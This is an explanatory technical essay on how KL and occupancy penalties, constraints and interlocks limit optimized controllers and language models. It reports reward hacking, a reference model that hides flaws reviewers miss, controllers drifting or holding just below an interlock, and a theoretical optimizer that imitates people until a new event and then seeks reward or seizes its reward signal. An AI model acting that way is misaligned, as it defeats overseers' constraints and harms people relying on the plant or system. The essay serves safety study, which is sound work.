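A KL limit loose enough to allow large improvements therefore gives little protection against rare events. Large improvements don't have to come with this risk. For example, choosing the best of 1,000 replies by their true reward would improve the average by 3.2 standard deviations, but would raise the probability of the one-in-a-million event to at most one in 1,000. Developers who want both improvement and protection should therefore limit the largest probability ratio, though this is harder in reinforcement learning than when choosing among samples.

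Capability may also change the reference itself. If a weak reference model produces a certain exploit of the reward once in a billion replies, making the exploit routine takes 20.7 nats. A stronger reference that can predict how its replies will be scored might produce it once in a thousand, so making it routine would take only 6.9 nats. The same β would then protect less, even with the same reward and training method. This argument rests on the formula, and the comparison of two policy sizes provides no evidence for it.

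The problem is harder when the reference is capable but developers can't trust it. Suppose a model hides a flaw that reviewers miss in one of every hundred programs it writes. If this model is the reference, a policy that behaves the same way has zero divergence from it. A policy that hides a flaw in every program has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which is about the minimum needed for an improvement of three standard deviations.

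Dropping the habit altogether would move the policy only 0.01 nats from the reference, so the penalty would do little to preserve the habit if the reward could detect the flaw. If the reward can't detect it, staying close to the reference preserves it. The overoptimization experiments did not test this case, because they started from ordinary models and measured how imperfect rewards mislead training. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can.

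## Do familiar actions keep a plant in familiar conditions?

A controller can respond to every situation almost as operators would and still take the plant into conditions they rarely saw, because the effects of small differences in action can accumulate. A KL penalty on actions compares what the two policies do in a given situation, but not how often they bring that situation about.

### A slow drift in a tank

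Suppose a tank's level should be 100 centimeters. Once a minute, operators make an adjustment that raises or lowers the level. On average they correct 5% of the deviation from the target, and their adjustments vary around that average with a standard deviation of σ. If *x* is the deviation and ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, then

$$x_{t+1} = 0.95\,x_t + \sigma\,\varepsilon_t$$

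The average deviation is zero. The variance *V* settles where *V* = 0.95²*V* + σ², which makes the level's standard deviation about 3.2σ.

Now suppose a controller does the same but adds a constant push of 0.5σ. In every situation, its adjustments have the same spread as the operators' and a mean 0.5σ higher, so its divergence is 0.5²/2, or 0.125 nats per decision. The level rises until the 5% correction cancels the push, when 0.05*x* = 0.5σ. It then averages 10σ above the target, or about 3.1 of its usual standard deviations.

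The table uses σ = 1 centimeter and an assumed overflow level of 116 centimeters. It also includes a second controller, which pushes up by 0.5σ one minute and down by 0.5σ the next.

| | Divergence per decision | Average level | Share of time above 116 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 0 | 100 cm | About 1 minute in 3 million |
| Alternating push | 0.125 nats | 100 cm | About 1 minute in 3 million |
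| Constant push | 0.125 nats | 110 cm | 3% |

The penalty is the same for both controllers, although one is harmless and the other would make the tank overflow for about 44 minutes a day.

The level follows one bell curve under the operators and another of equal width under the constant push, with centers 3.1 standard deviations apart. The KL divergence between the two curves is 4.9 nats, or 39 times the divergence per decision. The chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm and then subtracts 1, is about 17,000.

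The factor of 39 depends on how strongly the operators correct deviations. If they correct a fraction *k* of the deviation each minute, the factor is (2 − *k*)/*k*, which is 3 when they correct half and 199 when they correct 1%. Drift is therefore most likely in slow variables that operators mostly leave alone.

Even a small reward for a higher level can lead an optimizer to add the constant push. Suppose engineers add 0.025 units of reward a minute for each centimeter above the target, because a fuller tank helps keep the next unit supplied. A one-centimeter rise fades by only 5% a minute, so it adds 20 × 0.025, or 0.5 units of reward, in total. With β = 1, the policy with the highest penalized reward is exactly the operators' policy plus a constant push of half a centimeter. The push gains 0.25 units of reward a minute and loses 0.125 to the penalty.

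A limit on divergence summed over the whole run would restrict this drift, because the divergence in levels at any minute can't exceed the total up to then. But the total grows just as fast for the harmless alternating controller.

### Correlated proxies

Rewarding a higher level makes sense while operators run the tank, since they rarely let it get near overflowing. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of a proxy on this kind of agreement with the true reward. They call a proxy reward *r*-correlated if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

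Under this definition, a policy with mediocre results isn't reward hacking if it still beats the reference. The two rewards can also differ by any amount in situations that the reference rarely reaches. An earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues was much stricter, and only a rescaled copy of the true reward could satisfy it. Learned rewards often fit the newer definition. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that *r* is at least 0.8 if a reward model's mean squared error on reference behavior is at most 20% of the true reward's variance.

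Their main theorem uses the occupancy measure, μ, which is the distribution of situations and actions that a policy produces when it runs. They discount later situations, so these count for less. Write *J*(π, *R*) for a policy's average true reward, *J*(π, *R̃*) for its average proxy reward, and σ with a subscript for each reward's standard deviation under the reference. Then

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right)$$

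The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference, then subtracts *r* times the true reward from the proxy. This difference has mean 0 and variance 1 − *r*² under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the reference times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The proxy's gain can therefore exceed *r* times the true gain by at most √(1 − *r*²) times the square root of the divergence, and rearranging gives the theorem.

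Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, which in the tank corresponds to an average level 2.7 centimeters above the target. If the proxy improves by one standard deviation, the most that this divergence allows, the true reward improves by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. If the proxy improves by only half that much, the true reward could fall slightly. For the constant push, with a divergence of 17,000, the theorem only rules out a fall of more than about 94 standard deviations, which is no protection in practice.

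The theorem suggests maximizing the proxy reward minus a penalty on the square root of the chi-squared divergence, with a coefficient of σ_*R̃*√(1 − *r*²). To calculate *r*, engineers must measure the true reward on at least a sample of the reference's behavior. The bound also applies only to policies that stay within situations and actions the reference could produce. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where no policy has a positive bound, even though some policy improves both rewards. Choosing the policy with the highest bound would still rule out reward hacking in those cases, since copying the reference has a bound of zero.

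### Why a penalty on actions can't give this guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on the divergence between action distributions can give a similar guarantee. The result covers KL, chi-squared and every other divergence in the same broad family, with any fixed rule for turning the average divergence into a penalty. For each such penalty and any correlation *r* below 1, there is an environment where some policy scores higher than the reference on the penalized proxy but has a lower true reward.

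Their construction works much like a plant that can be clean or fouled and, once fouled, stays fouled for the rest of the run. The proxy reward is wrongly higher when the plant is fouled, but the two rewards agree often enough elsewhere to keep their correlation at *r*. While the plant is clean, the reference takes the fouling action 1% of the time and the other policy takes it 2% of the time, a divergence of only 0.004 nats. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, the clean condition makes up half of the weighted time spent in these two conditions under the reference and a third under the other policy.

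If the two probabilities are 0.1% and 0.2% and the horizon is correspondingly longer, the divergence falls to 0.0004 nats, but the effect on the time spent fouled is almost the same. The penalty can therefore be arbitrarily small while the harm stays about the same size.

The problem doesn't arise in ordinary RLHF because the model chooses every token in its reply. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that KL penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent in this case. They expect the two penalties to differ for language models trained on multi-turn conversations or tasks with tools. There, the user's messages and the tools' outputs correspond to the plant's response.

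### Glucose, traffic and a pandemic

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in simulators where they knew the true reward. In the glucose task, a controller gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, but the proxy prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin. The reference imitates a hand-tuned PID controller. In the traffic task, optimizing average speed leads a car to block a highway ramp, and the reference imitates a standard model of human driving. In the pandemic task, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy ignores the political consequences.

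They trained each combination of penalty and coefficient with five random seeds. The table gives the median true reward at each penalty's best coefficient. Values closer to zero are better. The occupancy rows cover situations and actions together.

| | Glucose (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 |
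| KL on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 |
| KL on occupancy | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.73 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 |

In the glucose task, policies trained with a KL penalty on actions did not improve on the reference at any coefficient from 0.00003 to 0.6. The penalized policy tended to give slightly less insulin than the reference in each situation, and the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. This is the same kind of failure as the constant push in the tank. Penalizing occupancy instead achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward did.

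In the traffic task, the policy trained with a KL penalty on actions did substantially better than the reference policy, probably because blocking the ramp requires an unusual action. Human drivers almost never stop there indefinitely. A penalty on actions can discourage a hack like that, but it may not discourage one made of many ordinary-looking steps.

In the glucose task, most of the advantage came from measuring occupancy rather than from using chi-squared. KL on occupancy did nearly as well as chi-squared on occupancy, and chi-squared on actions did slightly worse than KL on actions. In traffic, including actions in the occupancy measure also mattered. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalized the occupancy of situations alone, chi-squared gave −2.18, barely better than the reference and worse than either penalty on actions. In the pandemic task, though, penalizing situations alone worked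 best, and KL reached −10.24.

These results depend on well-chosen coefficients, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward. In traffic, lowering the coefficient for KL on actions from 0.00025 to 0.0001 worsened the median from −1.33 to −45.72. The occupancy penalties had similarly sharp thresholds.

In RLHF, where the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, chi-squared gave steadier results than KL. At the best coefficients, the median win rate against the starting model was 52.8% with chi-squared and 51.5% with KL. One of the five KL runs fell to 11.9%, while the worst chi-squared run scored 52.0%.

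### Estimating occupancy with a discriminator

A policy's action probabilities are available directly from the policy, but its occupancy measure depends on how the environment responds. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of two occupancy measures with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell which policy produced a given situation and action. Each round of training has four steps:

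1. Run the policy in training and the reference policy, and collect the same number of runs from each.
2. Train the discriminator to give high scores to samples from the policy in training and low scores to samples from the reference.
3. Reduce the reward for situations and actions that the policy in training produces more often than the reference.
4. Update the policy using the adjusted rewards.

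With enough data and perfect training, the discriminator's score equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two occupancy measures. For example, the controller with the constant push produces a tank level of 110 centimeters about 130 times as often as the operators do, so a discriminator given only levels should score that level at about 4.9. A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of the score, while a chi-squared penalty uses the score's exponential and so rises much faster in unfamiliar conditions.

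The exponential also makes chi-squared harder to estimate. In the tank, about half of the chi-squared divergence of 17,000 comes from levels above 120 centimeters, which the tank reaches only 0.09% of the time under the controller and almost never would under the operators. Laidlaw and colleagues limited how much the discriminator could change the reward and ignored the highest and lowest 1% of values when estimating the divergence. These steps kept training stable, but in the tank, dropping the highest 1% would remove almost four-fifths of the divergence.

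Training can also go wrong when the penalty is strong. In the glucose task, the chi-squared penalty on occupancy scored −47.5 at a coefficient of 0.01 but −113.3 at 0.05. The stronger penalty should have kept the policy close to the reference, which scored about −72.6, so the lower score probably came from errors in estimation or optimization.

The greatest difficulty for plants is that the policy must run while it is still learning. The glucose experiments used 500 rounds of 100,000 decisions each, which would take 95 years on a live reactor at one decision a minute. The plant's data historian can supply samples of the operators' behavior, but only a simulator or a live plant can show what conditions a new controller would produce. With a simulator, the estimate of those conditions depends on the simulator's accuracy, including in the unfamiliar conditions that the penalty is supposed to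 detect.

The discriminator must also receive the relevant measurements. If a catalyst is losing activity and no sensor detects it, conditions can look familiar when they are not. An occupancy penalty discourages improvement as well as drift, since it penalizes a controller for keeping the tank's level steadier than the operators did.

### Limits on commands and readings in live cooling trials

Engineers can also specify what a plant must not do, regardless of what operators usually did. DeepMind and Google did this for data center cooling. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system the two companies built in 2016 to recommend settings for Google's data centers. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), managers decided whether to follow the recommendations,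 which cut the cooling systems' energy use by about 40%. In 2018, Google let the system control cooling directly at several data centers. 9to5Google reported that a local control system checked each command before carrying it out.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues worked with Trane, which makes building management systems, to adapt the algorithm to two other sites (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). One was a university's cooling plant, and the other served a complex of shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, the controller chose 12 settings, including water temperatures and how many pumps to run.

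The program had to satisfy 59 constraints on its commands and 24 on sensor readings. It considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings, all of which met the constraints on commands, so it could guarantee those. Constraints on readings required predictions. Ten neural networks estimated the highest or lowest value each reading would reach over the next 15 minutes, and the program rejected a combination if the average of the ten predictions plus one standard deviation broke a limit. With an upper limit of 45°F, for example, it would reject an average of 44.6°F with a standard deviation of 0.5°F, but accept an average of 44.8°F with a standard deviation of 0.1°F.

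Limiting a controller's commands doesn't limit the conditions they lead to. In the tank, the constant push and the usual correction cancel at 110 centimeters, so the controller's average adjustment there is zero. A limit on the size of each adjustment would not reveal that the level had moved. A limit on the level itself would, but the controller can enforce that limit in advance only if it can reliably predict the level.

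Predictions learned from familiar operation were not reliable enough in these trials. The existing rule-based controller had used many of the same settings throughout its records, so networks trained on those records often predicted from the plant's condition alone and couldn't be used to distinguish safe commands from unsafe ones. Luo and colleagues tested the networks by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. They also selected the inputs by hand and eventually trained only on data from the learned controller, although they had about ten times as much from the rule-based one.

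Some of that new data came from deliberate exploration. In 5% of decisions, the controller favored promising settings whose effects were uncertain, within the same constraints. In the rest, it penalized uncertainty. Luo and colleagues describe this penalty as a form of behavior regularization because the networks' predictions tend to differ less for familiar actions.

In the trials, the learned controller used about 9% less energy than the rule-based one at one site and 13% less at the other. The two controllers ran on alternate days for three months at each site, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. This method gives stronger evidence of savings than the before-and-after comparisons in the 2,000-hour study of server-room cooling. Both controllers kept sensor readings within the limits at similar rates, and both broke some limits, partly because the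 team had set a few too tightly.

Writing the constraints was difficult. Facility managers could easily recognize a violation when they saw one, but they could not list every violation in advance. Some constraints conflicted, leaving the controller with no allowed action. Others prohibited settings that the rule-based controller had been using. Engineers found these errors because the constraints restricted the controller too much. A missing constraint is harder to find because nothing looks wrong until the controller does something the constraint would have prohibited.

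A limit on a sensor reading also depends on the sensor's accuracy. In one case, the temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the reading was not allowed to exceed 45°F. The learned controller set the chiller to 47°F, which produced a reading of 45°F on the main pipe. Luo and colleagues count this as a useful adjustment for poor calibration. But if the main pipe's sensor was the inaccurate one, the water was 2°F too warm even though the controller met the constraint.

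### Correcting actions as the plant runs

A separate program can also adjust a controller's actions while the controller runs. For their simulated polymer reactor, Durkin and colleagues trained a network that took the plant's condition and a proposed action and predicted the sum of the errors in polymer concentration and temperature. Before carrying out an action, the program changed it slightly in the direction that lowered the predicted sum.

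Suppose the controller proposes no change in coolant temperature, but the predicted cost is lowest for a reduction of 4 degrees. If the predicted cost at the proposed action falls by one unit per degree of cooling and the step size is 0.5, the correction lowers the coolant temperature by half a degree. The network's structure ensures that the predicted cost has only one minimum in each condition, so the correction can't get stuck at a worse one.

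The correction helped a weak controller much more than a strong one. The table gives average scores, where 0 is the worst recorded run and 100 is the best. The two product changes are between the same two grades, in opposite directions.

| | Start-up | Change to the hotter grade | Change to the cooler grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Imitation | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
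| Imitation, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

The score of 4.7 is evidence that copying familiar actions doesn't ensure familiar results. Durkin and colleagues attribute the score to the many slow-reacting controllers in the records, but that alone doesn't explain why imitation did so much worse than the average recorded run. Small errors in each action may also have accumulated, as they do in the tank.

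For implicit Q-learning at start-up, the correction lowered the average score slightly but raised the worst score from 72.7 to 81.1. This could be worthwhile where a single bad run does serious harm.

The correction, which Durkin and colleagues call a safety layer, does not enforce a limit on temperature or any other reactor variable. It only moves actions toward a lower predicted cost, and the prediction comes from the same kind of records as the controller. Their cost network had an average error of 2.20, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary network without the single-valley structure. It still gave better control, apparently because its corrections were more consistent. The two networks often gave opposite corrections to the coolant temperature, so accurate cost predictions do not show that a correction is in the right direction. The correction also caused some overshoot, and the team had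 to tune the step size to avoid instability.

### Interlocks

An interlock is a separate device or program that acts when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, regardless of what the controller commands. A float switch set a little below 116 centimeters could close the tank's inlet valve. The switch would almost never trip under the operators, but the controller with the constant push would trip it several times a day. As long as the float and the valve work, the interlock prevents an overflow whether or not anyone understands why the level rose. Frequent trips would also alert engineers to the drift.

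The level could still average nearly 110 centimeters between trips, so the interlock doesn't return the tank to familiar conditions. If trips reduce the controller's reward, the controller may learn to hold the level just below the switch. An interlock also can't respond to a hazard it has no way to measure. If it shares a sensor with the controller, one faulty reading can make both fail, so the interlock needs its own sensor and its own way to act on the plant.

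The building systems in the trials by Luo and colleagues had related safeguards outside the learned controller. The systems checked each command and could change it before it reached the equipment. The rule-based controller took over automatically if the learned one broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. Staff could also switch the learned controller off at any time, and only Trane could switch it back on.

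Returning control to a familiar policy works only if that policy can recover from the conditions at the handover. If operators take over the tank at 110 centimeters, their usual corrections halve the deviation about every 14 minutes, which is fast enough if the level is steady. There may be much less time in a reactor. In the simulation by Durkin and colleagues, the reaction runs away at about 365 kelvin, only 10 degrees above the setpoint for one of the ordinary products. An interlock there has to act while cooling can still stop the reaction. Engineers have to work out how early that is from the chemistry and the cooling capacity, because operators' records may not include a runaway.

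## What if the reference is only a model of the people it imitates?

Nobody knows the exact probabilities of the operators' actions, so engineers compute a controller's divergence from an imitator, which is a model trained to predict what the operators did. A controller can stay close to the imitator and still do things that no operator would do.

### Three divergences

Training an imitator raises the probabilities it gives to recorded actions. With enough records, this amounts to minimizing the KL divergence of the people from the imitator, which averages over what people do. The penalty limits the divergence of the system from the imitator, which averages over what the system does. Safety depends on the divergence of the system from the people, which is

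$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{people}}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{imitator}}) + \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{imitator}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{people}}(a)}$$

The last term measures how much the imitator overestimates people's probabilities for the actions that the system takes. Training the imitator barely limits this term, because if people never take an action, the probability that the imitator gives it affects the training loss only by slightly lowering the probabilities of other actions.

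Cohen and colleagues use an example with two outcomes to show that the gap can be infinite. Suppose operators never fully open the coolant valve under some condition, the imitator assigns a 1% probability to opening it fully, and the controller copies the imitator exactly.

| Divergence | What keeps it small | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Operators from imitator | Training the imitator | 0.01 nats |
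| Controller from imitator | The penalty | 0 |
| Controller from operators | Nothing | Infinite |

The example works for any probability above zero, so it can occur even when the imitator is accurate. An optimizer can also depart from the reference it starts from, and with a budget of 1 nat, a controller could open the valve fully up to 36% of the time.

### Why imitators can't rule actions out

The imitator in this example isn't making a mistake. A limited number of records can't show that operators would never do something, so a careful imitator leaves some probability for it. Suppose an imitator starts with a count of one for each of three valve moves and adds the recorded counts. If operators have never opened the valve fully in a condition, the imitator's probability for that move depends on how often the condition came up:

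| Recorded decisions in this condition | Imitator's probability of a full opening | Divergence if the controller always does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.9 nats |
| 10 | 7.7% | 2.6 nats |
| 0 | 33% | 1.1 nats |

The penalty is therefore weakest in unfamiliar conditions, where engineers would most want it to be strong.

Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how people choose their actions. A program of *n* bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the data. The imitator's prediction, ξ, is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

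Write *K* for the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something, so that simple things have a small *K*. Suppose an event *E* happens for the first time, after a history *h*. Let *U* be the reward function and *v* any target below the highest achievable value. The theorem states that some policy achieves more than *v* while its divergence from the imitator, over the whole rest of the run, satisfies

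$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) \;<\; \big[\,d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h))\,\big]\ln 2$$

The constant *d* covers the code for searching through policies and applying Bayes' rule. The last term is there because the search needs a number that tells it when to stop. (Cohen and colleagues print a looser bound, which divides by log 2, but their proof supports this one.)

The proof has four steps. Write Δ for the sum in brackets.

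1. Take any program that predicts people's actions. Write a new version that makes the same predictions until *E* happens and from then on predicts a policy that achieves more than *v*.
2. The change adds at most Δ bits, so the new version starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight.
3. Until *E* happens, both versions make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
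4. Repeat this for every program. When *E* happens, at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight predicts the reward-seeking policy. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that this policy gives it, and the log-ratio is at most Δ ln 2.

Suppose one hypothesis about the reactor's operators is that they always act cautiously, and another is that they act cautiously until the plant first runs on a new catalyst, then do whatever raises the reward. Records from before the new catalyst fit both equally well, so the only reason to favor the first hypothesis is that it is shorter.

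The bound doesn't depend on how cautious the people were or how long the run lasts. An optimizer could imitate people, adding no divergence, until something unprecedented happened, and then switch permanently to the reward-seeking policy.

Cohen and colleagues call *d* small but don't estimate it. If Δ were 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of text, the bound would be 693 nats, far more than a typical budget for one conversation. But the earlier controller that opens the valve one point further than operators do accumulates 180 nats a day, so it would pass 693 in under four days. The theorem is therefore more worrying for systems that run for a long time under a limit on each decision.

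The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists close to the imitator, but it does not show that training would find it. Such a policy is a safety problem only if near-maximal reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues assume it is, mainly because they have in mind a system that could get the most reward by taking control of the reward signal. A less capable controller might do harm by exploiting an ordinary flaw in its reward.

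### How much does more data help?

The bound contains no term for the amount of training data. More data helps only because it includes more of the simple events, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest event that was new to someone in the past month with the simplest that was new in their second month of life.

They prove that this help comes extremely slowly. Over time, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof treats reaching a particular time step as an event. Reaching step ten million, for example, is new when it happens but takes few bits to describe. However much data an imitator has, some later step number has a short description.

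This result guarantees that a simple new event will eventually occur, but possibly long after the plant has closed. Whether one comes soon depends on the plant. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### The silent teacher

To test whether any of this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues ran the experiment described earlier, in which a language model learned to play a teacher. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text, generated the student's replies and served as the teacher's reference policy. A separate sentiment model scored each reply from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores.

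To keep the teacher within its budget of 10 or 20 nats, part of its network set the share of the remaining budget to use on the next token. The program then mixed the teacher's own probabilities with Mixtral's to match that share, and subtracted the chosen token's log-ratio from the budget. The budget reached its final value halfway through the 6 million training steps.

They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it is defensible, since the question was what a successful optimizer would do, but the results therefore don't show how often training succeeds.

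The 20-nat teachers settled into the silence described earlier. They also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies and more reward. The 10-nat teachers' budget was too small to change the spacing or ensure that the student stayed silent, but they still used almost all of it trying to establish the pattern.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The 95% margins of error are about 5 percentage points or less.

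| Comparison | Which was better | Which was more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat teacher | 88.7% to 11.3% | 96.0% to 4.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat teacher | 84.7% to 15.3% | 71.0% to 29.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 82.3% to 17.7% | 85.7% to 14.3% |

Optimization thus made the teacher worse and, if anything, easier to predict.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the trained teachers were further from real people than from Mixtral. A policy within 10 nats of real conversations can do something every time only if it happens in at least one in *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, of those conversations. They doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just written "I didn't want to bother you." They had no count of silent teachers in the training data, so this is a guess. The argument also strictly applies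 only to a teacher that always falls silent. If a teacher within 10 nats of Mixtral fell silent in half its conversations, silence would have to occur in fewer than about one in 2 billion real conversations to support the same conclusion.

The experiment is good evidence that an optimizer can use a modest budget to lock a language model into simple, unusual behavior. It is weaker evidence that imitation error causes this, because a reference that matched real teachers exactly might also allow some silence, and the researchers had no such reference for comparison.

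They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test the theorem's premise that reward-seeking policies have short descriptions, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. They also consider both Mixtral and their training method too weak to show the predicted failure in full. Solomonoff induction can't be computed exactly, but they defend it as a model of very careful, open-minded reasoning, which better imitators may come to resemble.

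### Imitators that are too sure

Some imitators have the opposite fault. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2021) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that a KL penalty toward an imitator can make learning slow and unstable, or prevent it altogether. This can happen when the imitator is a neural network that outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, a common choice for continuous actions.

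Near the demonstrations, the spread of the network's predicted actions reflects how much the experts' actions varied. Nothing in training rewards a wide spread elsewhere, and Rudner and colleagues found that it fell toward zero there, making the network most confident where it had no data.

If the spread collapsed from 2 points to 0.05 points, the three-point valve departure would add 1,800 nats to the penalty instead of 1.1. The force pulling the controller's average toward the imitator's would also grow 1,600-fold.

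Rudner and colleagues tested this on simulated walking and running robots. They fixed the imitator's average actions at a level that earned 60% of the best performance and lowered only its variance from 0.01 to 0.001. As the variance shrank, the penalty and the training gradients grew sharply, and the robots learned less or became unstable. Below 0.001, the numbers grew too large for the computer to handle.

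A minimum variance of about 0.01, which all the neural-network imitators already had, didn't solve the problem. It limits the size of the penalty, but the penalty still pulls the system toward the imitator's poor guesses in unfamiliar situations. To prevent this, the variance has to increase away from the data.

They got this widening from a Gaussian process, a model that predicts from similarity to recorded examples and becomes less certain as similarity falls. In a task where a simulated hand opened a door, they gave every imitator the same average actions, which alone succeeded about 80% of the time. The trained policy succeeded nearly 100% of the time with the Gaussian process's spread, but with the spread from neural-network methods, including ensembles of networks, its success rate never exceeded 20% and later fell.

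This remedy suits a simulator better than a reactor. Rudner and colleagues want a wide spread in unfamiliar situations because it lets the robot explore, but that freedom worries Cohen and colleagues. Suppose that in a rare upset, the imitator's average valve setting is 30%, an expert would choose 60%, and closing the valve completely would be dangerous. With a spread of 20 points, either move adds only 1.1 nats. With a spread of 0.5 points, either adds 1,800. The uncertain imitator therefore hardly discourages the dangerous move, while the overconfident one blocks both the dangerous move and the correct one.

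### Gaps in operator data

None of the plant studies described earlier compared an imitator with what operators would do in conditions missing from the records, so applying either result to a plant is an inference. Still, several features of historian data make both faults plausible.

Upsets and start-ups are rare. Five start-ups of 100 hours each supply 30,000 one-minute records, but only five examples of a choice that operators make once per start-up. Suppose that operators waited all five times for the temperature to settle before adding more feed. By the counting rule, an imitator would give not waiting a probability of 1 in 7, so a controller that always skipped the wait would diverge from the imitator by 1.9 nats per start-up. A neural network that treated the 30,000 records as independent might instead put almost all its probability on details that happened to be the same in all five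 start-ups.

Rudner and colleagues found that on a running task, a Gaussian process fitted to one demonstration led to results as good as one fitted to 15. A few plant start-ups might therefore be enough for a useful reference if the controller can practice safely, which it can't do in offline training.

Records also mix the actions of people with different habits. If an imitator takes recent actions into account, a controller could start acting like the night shift, adding about ln 2, or 0.7 nats, of divergence, and then continue with little further divergence. If the night shift takes shortcuts that raise the measured reward, optimization favors making them permanent. The controller could also combine one shift's fast heating with another's late cooling, though no operator would do both.

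Durkin and colleagues describe a similar risk in polymer grade changes, where operators sometimes deliberately overshoot or undershoot a setpoint to save time, at the risk of breaking a constraint. The valve records show the overshoot but not why the operator thought it was safe that day. They also say experts' knowledge of these transitions is hard to document and standardize.

More data can't supply reasons that the historian never records, such as the pump noise in the earlier example. If operators open the valve fully only when they hear the noise, which happens 1% of the time, a perfectly trained imitator opens it fully at random 1% of the time. A controller that does the same has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from operators who hear no noise, because they never open the valve fully.

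TD3+BC, the method used in the server-room trials, has no separate imitator that could become overconfident. But its imitation term applies only in recorded situations, so the controller's behavior elsewhere depends on how its own network extrapolates.

Engineers could look for these faults before using a reference. They could leave whole start-ups or upsets out of the imitator's training data, then check whether the spread of its predicted actions widens on those events as its errors grow. For conditions that have never occurred, they could ask several experienced operators what they would do.

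### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the usual imitator with the one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the person to choose with the remaining probability.

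| | Leave valve alone | Open slightly | Open fully | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 19% | 1% | |
| Model B | 60% | 40% | 0% | |
| Model C | 70% | 25% | 5% | |
| **Pessimistic imitator** | **60%** | **19%** | **0%** | **21%** |

The models mostly agree here, so the imitator usually acts. In an unfamiliar upset, one model might assign probability 1 to the operator opening the valve fully, and another might assign probability 1 to the operator leaving it alone. The lowest probability that any model assigns to each action would then be zero, so the imitator would always ask the operator.

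If the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never overestimates the person's probability for any action. Every log-ratio against the imitator is then at least as large as the log-ratio against the person, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{people}}) \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{pessimistic}})$$

Limiting divergence from this imitator therefore also limits divergence from the person. A system within the limit cannot take an action that the person would never take. It can still take the person's rare actions much more often than the person does, which is the ordinary weakness of a KL limit.

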